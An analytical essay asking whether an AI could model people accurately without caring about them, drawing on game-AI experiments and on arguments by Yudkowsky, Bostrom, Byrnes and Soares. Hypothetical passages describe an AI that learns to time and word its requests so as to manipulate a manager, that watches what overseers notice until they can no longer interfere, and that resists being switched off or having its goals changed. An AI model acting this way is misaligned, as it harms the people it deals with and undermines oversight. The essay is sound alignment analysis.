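# Whether an AI would understand people without caring about them: empathy as a means and as a feeling

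## The question and the terms it needs

In everyday speech, "empathy" means both understanding what another person thinks and feels and feeling something on their behalf. The two usually occur together in humans, so using one word for both causes little confusion, but they might not occur together in artificial intelligence (AI). A machine could become very good at predicting people while giving their welfare no weight in its actions. Writers on AI have disagreed since at least 2009 about whether this is likely and what would prevent it.

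Suppose a company tells an AI to keep a warehouse running. Much of what the job requires, such as overtime, a new conveyor belt or closing a loading bay for a day, needs approval from a manager, who turns down many of the requests. Over some months, the AI learns that she refuses nearly anything that arrives late on a Friday, that an accident at her previous site left her nervous about forklifts, and that she is reassured when a request notes that the insurer has no objection. The AI begins to time and word its requests accordingly, and she approves more of them. It now has a working model of what worries and reassures her, and it has that model because the model helps it get her approval.

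There are three separate questions about this AI. The first is whether any capable system in its position would come to model the manager. The second is whether it can model her without feeling anything, or whether predicting a frightened person accurately requires something like fright. The third is whether the modelling changes what the AI wants, so that a system interested only in throughput comes to care a little whether she sleeps at night. Answering one of these questions doesn't settle the others. An AI could understand her perfectly, feel nothing and still want her to be well. It could also have something like her fear and use that only to write better requests. A display of understanding is therefore poor evidence of what a system wants.

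### Understanding, feeling and concern

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, wants and intentions to others and to predict their behaviour from them. *Growing decision-making*, a study of school-age children, states that children can represent other people's minds by age four and can follow a chain such as "I think that you think that he thinks" by late adolescence. The warehouse AI shows theory of mind if it predicts that the manager will schedule a full night shift because she wrongly believes the broken conveyor works again. A prediction based on the conveyor's true state would be different and less accurate.

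*Cognitive empathy* is working out accurately what another person thinks and feels, without necessarily feeling anything oneself. It overlaps heavily with theory of mind and differs mainly in requiring accuracy. An AI that attributes beliefs and moods to the manager but gets them wrong, taking her silence for consent when it is dread, has theory of mind and very little cognitive empathy. The reverse is less clear-cut but possible, as when a program reliably detects her anxiety from hedges and abrupt sentences but has no account of what she believes or will do next. How the knowledge is reached does not matter. The entry *Empathy* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts inferring someone's sadness from a diagnosis of depression and a general knowledge of the illness as cognitive empathy.

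*Affective empathy* is responding to another person's feeling with a similar feeling. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, counts a response as empathy in this sense only if someone has a feeling, it resembles the other person's, it comes from observing or imagining that person's state, and they know that the other person is its source. Without that knowledge, psychologists call the response emotional contagion, as when a newborn cries because another newborn is crying. A forklift driver who spends the morning near his manager might grow tense because she is tense, without knowing what is bothering her. He has affective empathy (or contagion, if he takes the tension for his own) but hardly any cognitive empathy. People who empathise strongly are not reliably better at working out what others think, and Singer reports no significant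 correlation between the two abilities.

*Concern* is a motive to see someone else do well for that person's own sake, with or without feeling. The psychologist Daniel Batson, whose work Alison Denham discusses, looked for an ultimate desire to benefit someone else, even when helping leaves the helper worse off. His experiments tried to rule out people who help for a reward, to escape punishment or to relieve their own discomfort. The warehouse AI has concern if it holds back a request that it knows the manager would sign, because she would lose a week's sleep by signing it, and accepts slower throughput as a result.

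That can be true without anything inside the AI resembling her worry. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry allows the same for people, since a detached recognition that someone is in need may be enough to move them. Concern doesn't guarantee understanding either. An AI could want the manager to be well and send her cheerful encouragement when a column of figures would have calmed her. Shared feeling can also occur without concern. A colleague who catches her anxiety badly enough may start avoiding her. Psychologists call this personal distress, and it centers on the colleague's own discomfort.

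### What different authors mean by "empathy"

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 as a translation of the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". English writers before him mostly said "sympathy". Neither word has since gained a settled meaning, so people arguing about AI can seem to agree or disagree when they do not.

In *Sympathetic Minds* (2009), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on the dangers of AI, uses "empathy" for predicting another mind by putting oneself in its place, and "sympathy" for feeling what the other feels. Philosophers who study how people know other minds use "empathy" in a similar way. Emotion Researcher's *Recent Work in the Philosophy of Empathy* quotes one definition of it as inner imitation that serves to gain such knowledge. In *Against empathy-by-default*, Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of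 brain-like AI, instead reserves "empathy" for the prosocial motive and calls the mental operation alone "empathetic simulation", because nobody praises the empathy of a torturer who is good at imagining himself in the victim's place.

| | Predicting another mind | Sharing another's feeling | Wanting another's good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yudkowsky | empathy, if done by simulation | sympathy | also sympathy, in part |
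| Byrnes | empathetic simulation | no separate word | empathy |
| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | cognitive empathy | empathy | sympathy, or empathic concern |
| Singer | theory of mind | empathy | compassion |

In Yudkowsky's vocabulary, the sentence "an advanced AI would have no empathy" is a claim about method. It would be true of a system that predicted the manager by statistics alone, even if it was never wrong about her. In Byrnes's vocabulary, it is a frightening claim about motive. The title of the psychologist Paul Bloom's 2016 book, *Against Empathy*, can also mislead. *Against Bloom* (Masterson, 2020) quotes him as saying that people who want to be good and caring are better off without empathy. He is arguing against affective empathy, and he hopes to protect concern.

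To standardize the terminology, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, polled a panel of researchers from several disciplines on which terms to keep. The panel largely agreed (85%) with replacing "cognitive empathy" by "mentalizing", the ability to attribute mental states, and 82.5% accepted a definition of empathy as experiencing others' affective states while keeping them distinct from one's own. The panel did not agree unanimously on any term. Writers on AI still use "cognitive empathy", probably because the debate depends on contrasting it with affective empathy.

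Research on language technology defines empathy even less clearly. *A Critical Reflection and Forward Perspective on Empathy and Natural Language Processing* (Lahnala, Welch and colleagues, 2022) classified 48 papers by how they described empathy. In 28 of them, the description was missing or vague, or readers had to guess it from the system's design. Much of this work treated a system as empathetic if it recognised an emotion and answered in a matching tone. A high score on such a test is evidence that the system can match a tone, but little evidence that it understands a person's situation, let alone feels concern for them.

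### What an agent wants

A *final goal* is something an agent pursues for its own sake. An *instrumental goal* is something it pursues because it helps with another goal. If the AI's only final goal is to keep the warehouse running, the manager's approval is instrumental to that goal, and her peace of mind is instrumental to getting her approval. In principle, we could test whether the AI values her peace of mind only as a means by making her approval unnecessary. If the company let the AI approve its own requests, it would no longer have a reason to consider her peace of mind, unless it was concerned for her and so had her welfare among its final goals.

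The *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named, holds that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal. On this view, a very intelligent system could have a goal as narrow as moving pallets. Intelligence here means skill at finding means to ends, and greater skill at that does not by itself supply better ends. Some people dispute the thesis, for example because they believe that moral truths exist and that a good enough reasoner would both discover them and be motivated by them.

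One can also accept the orthogonality thesis but doubt that it justifies alarm. A 2016 reply to Yudkowsky on the economics site Econlib called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry, because no creature is automatically nice, including humans. The argument for alarm needs the stronger premise that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice, which the writer did find plausible. This seems right, because the thesis denies that kindness is guaranteed but doesn't predict how likely it is. Byrnes makes a related point in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. When an imaginary opponent appeals to what a randomly picked mind would be like, Byrnes answers that minds do not appear out of nowhere. A machine's goals depend on the process that produces it.

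Three terms describe an agent's attitude towards people, based on what it wants. An agent is *caring* if it has concern for them. It is *indifferent* if it gives their welfare no weight in itself, whether or not its actions happen to harm or help them. It is *hostile* if it wants them to be harmed as an end in itself, rather than accepting the harm as a side effect.

The amount of damage an AI does is a bad guide to whether it is indifferent, hostile or caring. An indifferent warehouse AI that disables the fire alarms because false alarms stop the line may kill twenty people, while a hostile one with access only to the staff rota can do little more than give the manager miserable shifts. An indifferent AI may also be delightful to work with for years, because a calm manager is more likely to approve its requests, and a caring one that misjudges her need for rest may lock her out of her office.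 The "ruthless sociopath" of Byrnes's title lies and cheats whenever that is useful and has, in his words, "callous indifference" to who lives or dies. Such an AI could kill people without being hostile to them. Hostility would need a separate source, and Byrnes thinks people have one. *Social drives 1*, his account of human social instincts, distinguishes a "Sympathy Reward" from a "Schadenfreude Reward", which is a built-in drive towards spite.

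### Where a language model's goals come from

Early arguments about AI and empathy assumed that programmers would specify what an agent should maximise (paperclips, in the standard example) and that the agent would choose whichever action produced the most of it. Developers make a *language model* differently. They start with *pretraining*, in which they adjust a neural network until it predicts the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of mostly human-written text. Further training turns it into an assistant or agent. Much of this is *reinforcement learning*, which strengthens whatever behaviour gets a higher score, called *reward*. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (Fabes, Martin and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version in which people compare candidate answers, a second network learns to imitate their judgements, and its scores push the language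 model towards answers that people would prefer. For some tasks, the score comes instead from an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

No one has to write down a final goal at any step. If the warehouse AI is a language model, it receives the company's instruction as more text, added to the tendencies it already has from training. People have to infer those tendencies from the model's behavior or inner workings. It is hard to say in advance whether they will include caring about people. The training text contains a vast record of people looking after one another, but also of people manipulating one another. Raters reward answers that please them, which may not be the answers that do them good. Byrnes expects ruthlessness by default from systems that get their abilities by searching for whatever actions bring about a desired outcome, but not from systems that get them by imitating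 people. He thinks superintelligence will have to be of the first kind. A reader of his essay objected that reinforcement learning already makes up a growing share of language model training, which blurs this distinction.

There are four competing views on how understanding people relates to caring about them in an AI. The first is that understanding people is a tool and brings no concern for them, so the warehouse AI could know the manager's mind completely and still treat her as a mechanism that produces signatures. Yudkowsky's 2009 argument is the standard statement of this view. The second is that modelling other minds brings concern with it, because responding to others' emotions as if they were one's own is a natural by-product of how minds like ours learn. Beren Millidge represents this view, and Byrnes wrote *Against empathy-by-default* to rebut his 2023 essay. The third is that concern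 must be built in as something like feeling, on the model of the social instincts that evolution gave human beings. Byrnes supplies part of the case for it. He argues that programmers would have to go out of their way to make a superintelligence non-ruthless, as evolution did with people, and that nobody yet knows how, though he grants that even a ruthless AI could in principle create a good future for everyone. The fourth is that the right goal makes feeling unnecessary. If the manager's welfare is among the AI's final goals, the AI has reason to treat her well whether or not anything in it resembles her worry.

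## Why understanding people helps an agent reach its goals

All four views start from the same premise: an agent that deals with people will usually do better, whatever its goal, if it can predict them. Decision theory has a measure of how much better. The *value of information* is the payoff an agent can expect when it acts on knowledge of the other's state, minus the best payoff it can expect without that knowledge. Write *s* for the other person's state, *a* for the agent's action and *u*(*a*, *s*) for the payoff. Then:

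value of information = average over *s* of [max over *a* of *u*(*a*, *s*)] − max over *a* of [average over *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*)]

In the left-hand term, the agent sees the state before choosing, so it can pick the best action for each state. In the right-hand term, it has to pick one action for all states.

Suppose that each week the warehouse AI can send the manager a request or hold it back. Half the weeks she is receptive and approves the request, which gains the warehouse 10 extra pallets. The other half she is nervous and refuses it, which loses the warehouse 4 because she then looks harder at everything else. Holding back gains 2, from small improvements that the AI can make alone. If the AI can't tell the weeks apart, its best policy is to send every time, for an average of (10 − 4) / 2 = 3. If it can, it sends in the receptive weeks and holds back in the nervous ones, for an average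 of (10 + 2) / 2 = 6. Knowing her mood therefore gains the warehouse 3 pallets a week. The calculation counts only pallets, so the result is the same for an AI that gives her welfare no weight.

Knowledge is useful to an agent only if it would change what the agent does. If a refusal left the warehouse no worse off than not asking, the AI would send a request every week and could ignore the mood of the person it asks. Knowledge can even harm an agent when others know the agent has it. If two forklifts meet at a narrow aisle and one driver is visibly absorbed in his clipboard, the other driver, who has noticed this, must give way.

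### A competitive game and a cooperative one

In rock-paper-scissors, a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A player who picks each move a third of the time averages 0 against any opponent, without knowing anything about them. If the opponent plays rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each, the player does better by always choosing paper. Paper beats her rock, ties with her paper and loses to her scissors, so it averages 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 a round, while rock averages 0 and scissors −0.25. Knowing her habits can therefore raise a random player's average by 0.25 a round, and knowing each move in advance would raise it by 1.

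A rock-paper-scissors player who chooses at random, without trying to predict his opponent, won't lose on average, but he won't win either. *How much does it help to know what she knows you know?* (De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, 2013) describes programming competitions in which random play earned only an average score, because the stronger programs gained their points against predictable ones. The program that won in 2000 looked for patterns in its opponent's play and allowed for the possibility that its opponent was doing the same.

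Knowing the other player matters more in cooperation. Suppose two strangers must each go to one of ten equally good meeting places, and each gets 1 if they pick the same place and 0 if they don't. Picking at random secures an average of 0.1 whatever the partner does, and no other method can guarantee more. Two people who know each other's habits get 1 every time. Random play therefore secures only a tenth of what two perfect players could get here, whereas in rock-paper-scissors it secures all of it. To do well, at least one of the two has to know something about the other or be able to learn it as they play.

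An AI that wrongly assumes a human will play perfectly can score higher than it expected against an opponent, but lower than it expected with a partner. In an example from *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019), the AI expects 3 points against a human opponent and gets 7 when the human blunders. With a human partner who blunders, it expects 8 and gets 1.

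### Experiments with human partners

Carroll and colleagues tested this idea with a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, ladle it into a dish and serve it, and both get 20 points. One AI agent learned by *self-play*, practising with copies of itself. Another practised with a varied population of AI agents. A third practised with a small network that had learned to copy human moves, crudely, from roughly sixteen recorded games in each kitchen.

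Sixty people recruited online then played in five kitchens, each with one of the three agents. The agent that had practised with the imitation scored significantly higher overall than either of the others. It was ahead in three kitchens and about level with the better of the other agents in the remaining two. In one ring-shaped kitchen, the agents that had not been trained with human play tended to keep going either clockwise or counterclockwise, bumping into the human until the human gave way. The agent that had practised with the imitation usually followed the person's choice of route when it carried onions, but kept to its own route when it had a plate and a soup was waiting.

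The advantage over self-play was smaller with real people than in simulation. Carroll and colleagues attribute this partly to people learning the AI's habits and adapting to them. When an AI has no model of its human partner, the partner can compensate by modelling the AI. A bad model can also be worse than none. In simulation, a planning agent that relied on a slightly wrong model of its partner got stuck in loops and sometimes did much worse than a planner that assumed perfect play.

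Diplomacy is a harder test because it mixes cooperation and competition. Seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe and write their orders in secret. Only one can win, but players rarely get far without help from others. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, studied the version without messages, where players can signal their intentions only through their moves. An earlier self-play agent, DORA, was trained without human data and reached superhuman strength in a two-player version. In the seven-player game, it played well with copies of itself but poorly with anyone else. Good self-play in a two-player contest converges on a strategy that is safe against any opponent. When several players need one another, many conventions may work and people use only a few of them, so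 self-play may settle on conventions that people don't use.

The new agent, Diplodocus, assumes that the other players want to score but also tend to play as people do. During planning, it gives each player the payoff

*u* − *λD*

where *u* is the ordinary expected score, *D* measures how far the player's strategy departs from a network's imitation of human play, and *λ* sets how much that departure costs. A large *λ* keeps a player close to human habits. Diplodocus assumes a mixture of large and small values in the other players, but for most of the game it plays by a very small value itself. It therefore expects roughly human behaviour from others without tying itself to human habits.

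Bakhtin and colleagues ran 200 games with 62 people, with six humans and one AI in each game, so the average share of the points was one seventh, or about 14%. The two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26% over 50 games each, while DORA averaged 13%. Another agent, trained to exploit a plain imitation of people, averaged 23%. The margins of error were around 4 points, so the experiment does not clearly show that Diplodocus is better than that agent. Bakhtin and colleagues also do not claim to have beaten the best humans. The gap between Diplodocus and DORA is much larger, and starting from human data was not enough to close it. An agent that began by imitating people and then trained by self-play drifted away from human play, and in games among AI agents it scored 15%, while Diplodocus scored 28% or 29%.

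A second Diplomacy agent, Cicero, played the full game, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy by combining language models with strategic reasoning* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that infers the other players' beliefs and intentions from its conversations with them, then writes messages that serve its own plans. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Its score depended on the choices of six other people, and conversation let it predict and influence those choices.

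### What has changed since 2019

For some years, research on Overcooked seemed to show that self-play was not enough and that an agent needed human data or a wide range of partners. Carroll and colleagues had trained a separate agent for each kitchen, but they suspected that training a single agent to cope with any kitchen might also work, because the agent might have to learn more general ways of cooperating, perhaps the same ones people use.

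Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, found that this largely works. Their agents practised only with themselves, in many computer-generated kitchens, and could then cooperate with unfamiliar people in kitchens they had never seen. This weakens the case for the shared premise a little, because some of what looks like understanding a partner may be general knowledge of how to work in a kitchen, such as keeping doorways clear.

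*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows that practising with many partners helps an agent coordinate, beyond what it gains from practising in many layouts. In a simple foraging task, two agents score only if they stop at the same one of two places. Agents trained by self-play across many layouts did well in new layouts but worse with new partners. When both were new, they scored about half as much as an agent that had practised with many partners as well as in many layouts. Zhang and colleagues then had 73 people each play Overcooked with six different agents, in two kitchens new to their own agent. Their agent scored higher than the other five, and participants rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating.

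During training, this agent had to predict what the kitchen would look like a moment later, which it could not do well without some idea of what its partner was about to do. Versions without the prediction task scored lower. Although the agent had trained only with other AIs, it predicted human movements better than chance. Its internal state also came to encode how skilled its partner was, even though nobody had labelled the partners by skill. In one situation, the agent used this estimate to choose a pot for its onion. If its partner was competent, it chose the nearest pot, expecting the partner to fill that pot too. If the partner was a beginner, it chose a different pot to get at least one soup cooking.

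An agent thus no longer needs recordings of people to work with them tolerably well. It can learn a rough model of its partner by being trained to predict and to score well. Modelling the partner also helped in *Modeling Latent Partner Strategies for Adaptive Zero-Shot Human-Agent Collaboration* (2025), where, with data from 119 participants, an agent that inferred its partner's strategy earned higher team scores than two strong alternatives. But people remain harder for an AI to work with than other AIs are. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), AIs paired with one of 40 human participants generally scored lower than AIs paired with each other, apparently because people differ so much in how well they know the game.

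### From predicting moves to attributing beliefs and wants

Most of these agents do not obviously have a theory of mind. The imitation network in Carroll and colleagues' experiment maps what is on the screen to a likely move, without explicitly representing what the person believes or wants. Zhang and colleagues think their agent tracks broad skill rather than what a particular partner intends. *Observe, Share, or Predict?* (2026), which studies language-model agents cooperating in simulated environments, warns that neither better coordination nor accurate prediction of a partner is necessarily evidence that an agent attributes mental states. The experiments support the claim that predicting people helps an agent reach its goals, but it would take a further argument to show that it helps to predict them through their beliefs and wants.

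The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a thing will do: from its physical makeup, from what it was designed to do, or from the assumption that it has beliefs and wants and will act sensibly on them. He called the third method the *intentional stance*. Its advantage is that it requires little information. The AI would need the state of every neuron in the manager's head to predict her behavior from physics, but it can predict the full night shift from just her mistaken belief about the conveyor and her wish to clear the backlog. The AI can also use these two facts to predict what she will tell the head office and whether she will cancel the repair crew, even if it has never seen her do either.

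A record of someone's past behaviour is less useful in a new situation. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives an example from the game *Overcooked*. In a kitchen with both onions and tomatoes, a player might dislike onions and pick up only tomatoes. One agent had practised with many partners who moved around the kitchen in different ways but all wanted the highest score. When paired with a player who avoided onions, it added onions to the tomatoes and made worthless soup. An agent that could attribute wants to its partner could have inferred this preference from the first few tomatoes the player picked up.

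Dennett's argument depends on how much computation prediction takes, so it is weaker for a predictor with almost unlimited computing power. He imagined Martians who could forecast human behaviour from physics alone. He thought they would miss a real pattern, but they wouldn't need it to make their forecasts. No actual AI is anywhere near that position, and a system with limited computing power has good reason to use the same shortcut people do, which is to predict behaviour from beliefs and desires.

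### Levels of "I think that you think"

If modelling another mind helps an agent, modelling that mind's model of the agent might help even more. De Weerd and colleagues simulated players who differed only in how many levels of this reasoning they could do. A level-zero player expects his opponent to repeat her past moves. A level-one player expects her to reason that way about him. Suppose a level-one player has been playing scissors in rock-paper-scissors. He expects his opponent to predict scissors again and play rock, so he plays paper. A level-two opponent would foresee the paper and play scissors, and so on.

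De Weerd and colleagues simulated 20-round matches of rock-paper-scissors and averaged the results over 500 matches for each combination of learning speeds. Level-one players clearly beat level-zero players, and won nearly every round when both learned quickly. Level-two players beat level-one players by almost as much. Level-three players had only a small advantage over level-two players, and level-four players had none over level-three players. In that last pairing, the outcome depended mainly on which player learned faster.

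Rock-paper-scissors has only three moves, so the chain of reasoning soon returns to where it began. To check whether this explained the result, de Weerd and colleagues also tried a version with five moves and a bidding game that lasts several rounds, and found the same pattern. Their explanation is that a level-two player who meets a level-three player finds that none of his predictions work, loses confidence in them and begins to switch strategies, which makes him hard to predict. *Agent-based models for higher-order theory of mind* (2014) reports similar results for trading, where level one led to better deals, level two improved on it by considering what rival traders might offer, and levels above two added less and less.

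In some of the simulations, reasoning about minds isn't worth the effort. In rock-paper-scissors, a player seems to gain more from remembering more of the opponent's moves than from thinking about her beliefs. Theory of mind has a benefit beyond that of memory only in more complicated games, such as the bidding game. If a game has a best strategy that involves no randomness, a player who follows it is unlikely to lose to one who thinks hard about the opponent.

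In cooperation, thinking further ahead can do harm. Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination*, gave language-model agents fixed levels of theory of mind and had them play a game with two options, in which both players get 5 points if they choose differently and nothing if they choose the same. Pairs whose levels were exactly one apart always scored 75, the maximum. All the other pairs averaged between 0 and 22. Two level-one agents scored 0 for the same reason that two drivers meeting on a narrow road can both swerve to the same side, each assuming that the other will carry straight on. Mu and colleagues' remedy is an agent that tracks which level has best predicted its partner so far and responds to that level. Such an agent does better because it accurately estimates how its particular partner thinks, which is closer to cognitive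 empathy than to depth of reasoning.

Biologists and psychologists have used the same kind of reasoning to explain why people are good at understanding one another. In 1976, the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey proposed that primates owe their intelligence more to living together than to finding food or using tools, since companions are harder to predict than fruit trees and react to what one does. In the 1980s, Richard Byrne and Andrew Whiten developed the competitive side of this idea, which they called *Machiavellian intelligence*. On their account, social understanding spread because it let individuals deceive and manipulate others to their own advantage. De Weerd and colleagues designed their simulations to test that hypothesis. They found fairly natural competitive settings in which a second level of theory of mind helps, and further levels add less, which fits how far people usually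 go. These results make the hypothesis more plausible, but they can't establish that social understanding evolved this way in human ancestors. The simulations also covered only games in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and an ability that helps in those games may have spread because it helped with hunting or raising children together.

The evolutionary explanation applies only partly to AI. Social understanding can be useful to an AI as well as to a primate. But a language model may acquire much of it in pretraining, because predicting what people write often requires some grasp of what they think. It would then have this understanding before it could gain anything from dealing with people.

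### When people can no longer affect the outcome

The manager's mood matters to the warehouse AI because it needs her signature. Suppose the AI can now also hire an outside contractor, who gets the week's work done without her signature. If the other numbers stay the same, the value of knowing her mood depends on how good the contractor is.

| Pallets gained through the contractor | Best average without knowing her mood | Average when knowing her mood | Value of knowing |
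| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 6.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An agent's incentive to understand people depends on how much they can affect the outcome. An agent powerful enough to ignore their choices gains little by predicting them. For example, if hiring a contractor gets as much done as an approved request, the AI hires him every week and has no reason to track the mood of the person who approves requests.

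The value does not fall steadily, however. Knowing the manager's mood is slightly more valuable when the AI has a mediocre contractor than when it has none, because it then has something better to do in her nervous weeks. An agent that is gaining power may therefore have most reason to study people when it has alternatives to their cooperation but still does best with it. The table also leaves out the manager's power to interfere. If she could cancel the contract on finding out about it, the AI would want to know what she notices and what she would object to until she could no longer interfere. It would lose interest in people only after they had lost the power to obstruct it, too late for them to treat this as a warning.

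The game experiments give only indirect evidence on this point. Carroll and colleagues mention earlier successes of mixed human-AI teams in the video games *Dota* and *Capture the Flag*, and suggest that these may have come from the AI's own skill, with little need to understand its human partners. In their own experiments, the agent with the human model had no clear lead in a kitchen where neither cook can serve a dish alone, though a model of the partner should help most there. This was apparently because the imitation of human play was very poor in that kitchen.

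An AI that no longer benefited from understanding people might still be able to understand them. A language model that learned about human minds in pretraining keeps that knowledge after it stops being useful, and using it may take almost no resources. The AI would also still have a reason to understand the manager if its final goal were her welfare, or were to serve her preferences without being told what they are (as in an *assistance game*), because it would need facts about her that no contractor could replace.

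## The view that understanding people is a tool and brings no concern for them

Yudkowsky's argument for this view starts from how humans predict one another. In *Sympathetic Minds*, he claims that nobody could work out another person's mind as physicists worked out gravity, by observing it and building a theory from scratch. A brain is so complicated that a lifetime would be too short to come up with good hypotheses. But everyone has a brain very similar to the one they want to predict, and can put their own into a similar state to see what it does. Yudkowsky calls this "empathy". For example, an employee who wonders how his manager will react to a request late on a Friday can imagine receiving it himself at the end of a hard week.

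In Yudkowsky's account, sympathy evolved on top of the machinery for mirroring others. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in many kinds of trouble. She could in theory have evolved a more abstract wish for her relatives to get what they want, but that would have required an inborn definition of wanting. Shared feeling needed only a small change to the mirroring machinery that already existed. The same reaction was useful among allies, because someone who winces when his friends wince tends to avoid making them angry. Yudkowsky presents this history as a guess.

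A machine could skip both steps. An AI running on ordinary computers can move processing power from one job to another, so it doesn't need to push its own mind into the state it is trying to predict. It can run a separate model of the person, using whatever algorithms work best. The other mind is then "a hypothesis like any other hypothesis, just a little bigger", and the AI has no mirroring machinery from which shared feeling could develop. Yudkowsky's example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, but which needs people's help to do so. It predicts how people will react and picks whichever actions lead to the most paperclips, including those that make people well disposed towards it. If it helps, the machine may display a smile when it has made some paperclips, but it isn't happy about them.

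A single coherent design is enough to show that a mind could understand people without feeling anything for them, but it is less clear how far the argument applies to language models. Yudkowsky assumes a system that keeps its model of a person separate from the rest of itself, whereas a language model uses the same network to predict people and to choose its own words. He also associates happiness with reinforcement learning rather than with the pure maximiser he has in mind, and developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning. Neither difference gives a language model concern for people, but each removes a reason to be sure it has none.

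### Knowing what people meant

Bostrom accepts that a very intelligent AI would understand what its makers wanted, but he doesn't think this helps. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) discusses an AI whose goal is to please its sponsor, and which may find that the best way is to turn him into a grinning idiot. The sponsor wouldn't have wanted that, and the AI may well know it. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, gives Bostrom's answer for the similar case of an AI built to make people smile, which is that it knows what its makers meant, but its goal is to produce smiles. It would therefore care about what they meant only as a means to that goal. A common slogan for this is that the genie knows but doesn't care. The warehouse AI, for example, would want to know the company's real wishes for the same reason it wants to know the manager's moods, because the company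 can obstruct it.

If the makers want the AI to have the goal of doing what they mean, they have to build that goal in before the AI is clever enough to help. An instruction such as "become friendly once you understand friendliness" works only if the early system already contains something that picks out friendliness correctly and moves it to act accordingly. If the makers get this slightly wrong, the finished AI will be able to see the mistake but will have no motive to correct it.

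The point about timing fits language models badly, because pretraining gives them a good grasp of what people mean before anyone trains them to pursue goals. Whether developers can then get the models to pursue what people mean is the main issue for the fourth view. The point about motive still applies, because an AI can use this understanding either to serve people or to outmaneuver them.

### From possible to likely

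The orthogonality thesis is also only about what is possible. In a note to *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012), Bostrom says it doesn't show that any particular pairing of intelligence and final goal would be easy to build. But he thinks a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare. That was plausible when people expected programmers to write goals by hand. If goals come from training, the chance that an AI lacks concern depends on whether rewarding kind behaviour produces concern or merely something that leads to the same behaviour, and on whether any concern lasts as the AI becomes more capable.

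In *Niceness is unnatural* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that an AI will come to value kindness for its own sake if it grows up among other agents and is rewarded for treating them well. More hopeful people point out that sociopaths have not taken over the human population, apparently because people are good at spotting those who only pretend to care. Soares answers that kindness is just one way to win allies. An agent can also build a record of honesty, make its thinking easy for others to read, or merge with its allies. Training that rewards successful cooperation might produce any of these.

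Even an agent that adopted some of other people's goals might do so in an unfamiliar way. Many details of human kindness could have been different, such as how long patience lasts and which kinds of cheating provoke anger. Power corrupts people, and an AI might have a similar weakness with a different trigger, which nobody would know to guard against. Soares also finds it plausible that human empathy depends on how people's brains happen to model others, using the same machinery they use to model themselves. If so, imagining someone else's pain can easily cause pain of one's own. In an AI, many separate parts might serve the functions that pain serves in people, and its model of a suffering person might not connect to any of them.

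Soares's last argument is about an AI that starts to examine its own motives. Suppose training has made it kind to people in front of its camera but not to people it can't see. When it notices the inconsistency, it could become kind to everyone or to no one. A small tendency can decide which. For example, someone who enjoys sneering at his opponents may have a faint doubt about it and, after enough reflection, stop, even though the pleasure was always much stronger than the doubt.

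Some commenters on *Niceness is unnatural* thought the comparison with evolution proves little, because designers don't have to repeat evolution's search to copy what it found. If human empathy depends on modelling oneself and others with the same machinery, designers can try to build an AI that does the same. This is a good answer to the claim that kindness can't be engineered, but Soares was arguing against the hope that it will emerge by itself, which several of these commenters also doubted.

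One of these commenters also suggested that an agent that already values altruism, and approves of valuing it, will avoid changes that would remove it. Bostrom gives a general reason to expect this, which is that an agent is more likely to achieve its goals if its future self still has them. It therefore has an instrumental reason to protect its goals, whether they are concern for others or making paperclips. However, this applies only to what the AI already treats as a final goal. Soares is worried about an earlier stage, when the AI's kindness is still a loose set of habits.

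Soares shows many ways in which a trained mind could differ from a human one, but the weakest part of his case is the inference that such a mind would be dangerous. He doesn't show that most of the differences would matter. As one commenter noted, his argument depends on outcomes being very sensitive to such details. If people would recognise most trained minds as kind, his conclusion wouldn't follow.

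### How indifference leads to harm

On this view, people should expect indifference from an advanced AI. Yudkowsky suggests that they picture themselves as a useful machine with levers, something like a saw, rather than as the target of an enemy's hatred. Some levers make the machine produce coins and others might make it fire a bullet, so the operator, which stands for the AI, has to learn which to pull and in what order. The operator may study the machine very closely without bearing it any ill will.

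An indifferent AI might harm people because it has other uses for their resources. Bostrom argues that matter, energy and computing power help with almost any goal, and that even a modest goal can absorb unlimited amounts of them. An AI whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips can always use more resources to recheck the count. An indifferent AI might also harm people because they can interfere, for instance by switching it off or changing its goals. An AI whose only goal was to calculate digits of pi would therefore have reason to take what people need and to stop them from interfering, even though their suffering would not itself serve that goal.

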